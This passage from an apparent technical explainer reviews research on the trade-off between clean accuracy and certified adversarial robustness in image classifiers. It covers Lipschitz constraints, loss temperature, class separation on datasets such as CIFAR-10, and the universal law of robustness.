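Next, they prove that a bound from layer norms limits how much a ReLU network can bend. They measure bending along a straight line through input space by adding the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope to the size of the slope at each far end. For the absolute value |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4. If the layers' gains in the max norm multiply to k, the total is at most 2k. The network therefore needs a k of at least 2 to represent |x|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag line with nine bends and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 20, so it needs a k of at least 10, although it is no steeper than |x|.

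A penalty on k therefore discourages a winding decision function even if it is never steep. Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST with such a penalty. The penalty enlarged the region they could certify, but stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The same happened on the training images, so the network was failing to fit the data, not just to generalize. Adding layers helped only slightly.

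The theorem covers ReLU networks and max-norm gains. Huster and colleagues extend it to the L2 norm by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its max-norm gain, but the first layer of their own network for |x| has a max-norm gain of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. They also show that bounding two layers together lets a network represent |x| with a constant of 1, although the bound is still loose for other functions.

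GroupSort, introduced a year later, removes the difficulty with |x| by replacing ReLU. Another remedy is to keep ReLU and compute a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives one provably tighter than the product of layer norms, but notes that global constants can still be too conservative.

### The loss chooses the trade-off

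Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 are as expressive as unconstrained networks for classification, contrary to the common view. Dividing all the scores of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a network with a constant of at most 1 that makes exactly the same predictions. The constraint therefore limits the slope of the scores but not the shape of the decision boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a constrained network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

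Dividing by L also divides the margins by L, and ordinary cross-entropy is high when margins are small. Béthune and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a factor τ before computing the loss. They call τ a temperature, although the temperature in defensive distillation divides the scores. A slope limit of 1 with τ = 50 gives the same loss as a slope limit of 50 with τ = 1. In the example with ten points, raising τ from 1 to 50 would lead to the lone B example being classified correctly, without making the function any steeper.

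This effect appeared in a toy problem where each class has a large cluster with 90% of the data and a small one with 10%. The trained network fitted the small clusters when τ was high but ignored them as if they were noise when τ was low.

Lowering τ toward zero makes the loss depend only on the average margin, with wrong predictions counting as negative margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the best average margin can be almost as bad as guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. A very high τ lets the network overfit, as an ordinary network does. With a suitable τ, a constrained network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout.

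The existence proof requires classes that don't touch and allows a network of any size. It does not establish how many examples training needs to find the right boundary. For a fixed architecture, Béthune and colleagues still found that settings with higher clean accuracy gave lower robust accuracy.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same Lipschitz-constrained network on CIFAR-10 with two settings of one loss parameter. With the first setting, the loss ignores the overall size of the scores, so tiny margins are as good as large ones. With the second, larger scores lower the loss.

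| Loss setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scores ignored | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| Large scores rewarded | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The constrained architecture can therefore match an ordinary network's clean accuracy, but only without its robustness certificates. None of the settings tested did well on both clean accuracy and certified robustness.

### Are the classes too close together?

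A trade-off between robustness and accuracy would be unavoidable if images of different classes lay so close together that an attacker could turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the max-norm distance between each image and the nearest training image of another class. Their datasets included Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

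| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The images from different classes are all more than twice the attack size apart, so their attacked versions cannot coincide. The researchers had to leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

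Yang and colleagues then prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It divides the distance from the input to each class by r and picks the class with the smallest result. For an unmodified image, the result is 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A change of size r moves each result by at most 1, so no other class can have a smaller result than the correct one. This scaled distance is also smooth, since its slope is at most 1/r.

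The proof assumes that the classes are separated across the whole population of images, but the measurements cover only finite samples, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible image of each class, which nobody can compute. Using the distance to the nearest training image instead may not work, because that image can belong to the wrong class even if no image of another class is within the attacker's perturbation radius.

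Yang and colleagues examined what goes wrong in practice by training networks with several methods and attacking them with ten-step PGD at the usual perturbation sizes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 88.5% | 62.1% |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 93.4% | 52.6% |
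| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and gave half the robustness of adversarial training. These figures depend heavily on the settings, which the researchers did not try to optimize. Finlay and Oberman's own penalized network had done much better on both measures.

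The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93.5% under attack, but this accuracy and robustness did not carry over to new images. The network with the gradient penalty had only 25.3% robust accuracy even on its training images, so the penalty had not made it smooth enough.

If poor generalization causes part of the trade-off, methods that improve generalization should raise clean and robust accuracy together. On SVHN, adding dropout to one TRADES setting raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised both by smaller amounts for TRADES, but only clean accuracy for plain adversarial training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. Their results show that existing networks fall short of what is possible on these datasets, but they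 don't show that any practical method could close the gap.

### More parameters or more data?

Even if a smooth and accurate classifier exists, a network may be too small to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. For n training examples with d input values each, a model with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than their noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

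√(nd/p).

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd, where d is the number of values in each input and inputs are scaled to a length of about 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a model with p = 1.5 million parameters, the formula √(nd/p) gives a Lipschitz constant of about 10.

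The proof uses a property of high-dimensional space called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function has nearly the same value at most inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match n random labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L².

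The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent, and their inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain real noise. Without it, a small model might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The weights are not astronomically large.
- Squared error measures the fit. This fixes the size of the outputs, so dividing them by L, as Béthune and colleagues do, would ruin the fit.

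Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. The formula describes how the required size grows but does not predict how steep a particular network will be. The exact bound, restated in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), includes a factor of 1/512 and logarithms.

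Bubeck and Sellke make a rough comparison between their parameter requirement and experiments, though they call the comparison highly speculative. They assume that MNIST images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which gives a requirement of one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters. Even the LipNeXt networks of 2026 have only two billion.

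The law is also about how well a model fits its training data, and a classifier doesn't have to fit label noise to be accurate on new images. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error falls to the noise level might avoid the requirement.

Prach and Lampert found that the number of parameters is not the current obstacle on CIFAR-10. One of their Lipschitz-constrained networks had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at an L2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, but did much worse on test images. Huster and colleagues, in contrast, had seen a poor fit in 2018. Prach and Lampert's finding agrees with the LipNeXt results, in which a larger network trained without extra images had lower certified accuracy at the larger radii.

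Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with total computation held constant. More computation on the same images helped much less. The gains continued when they added artificial images, but eventually shrank for networks of a fixed size. They expect larger networks to help once the training set is orders of magnitude larger.

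A constructed problem illustrates why robust classification needs more data. Each input has many features equal to 1 or −1 and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and be right every time. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier must learn how the label depends on the large ones. If that dependence is arbitrary, the number of examples the robust classifier needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

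CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only 43% test accuracy. Training on directions 513 to 3,072, which contain 2% of the variance, was enough for 85%. When they kept both groups and removed the directions in between, an ordinary network reached 86%, but the certified accuracy of a network with a slope limit fell from 62% on complete images to 35%. Such a network can gain only a small margin from a direction in which the classes barely differ, so it has to give up much of the information that makes an ordinary network accurate.
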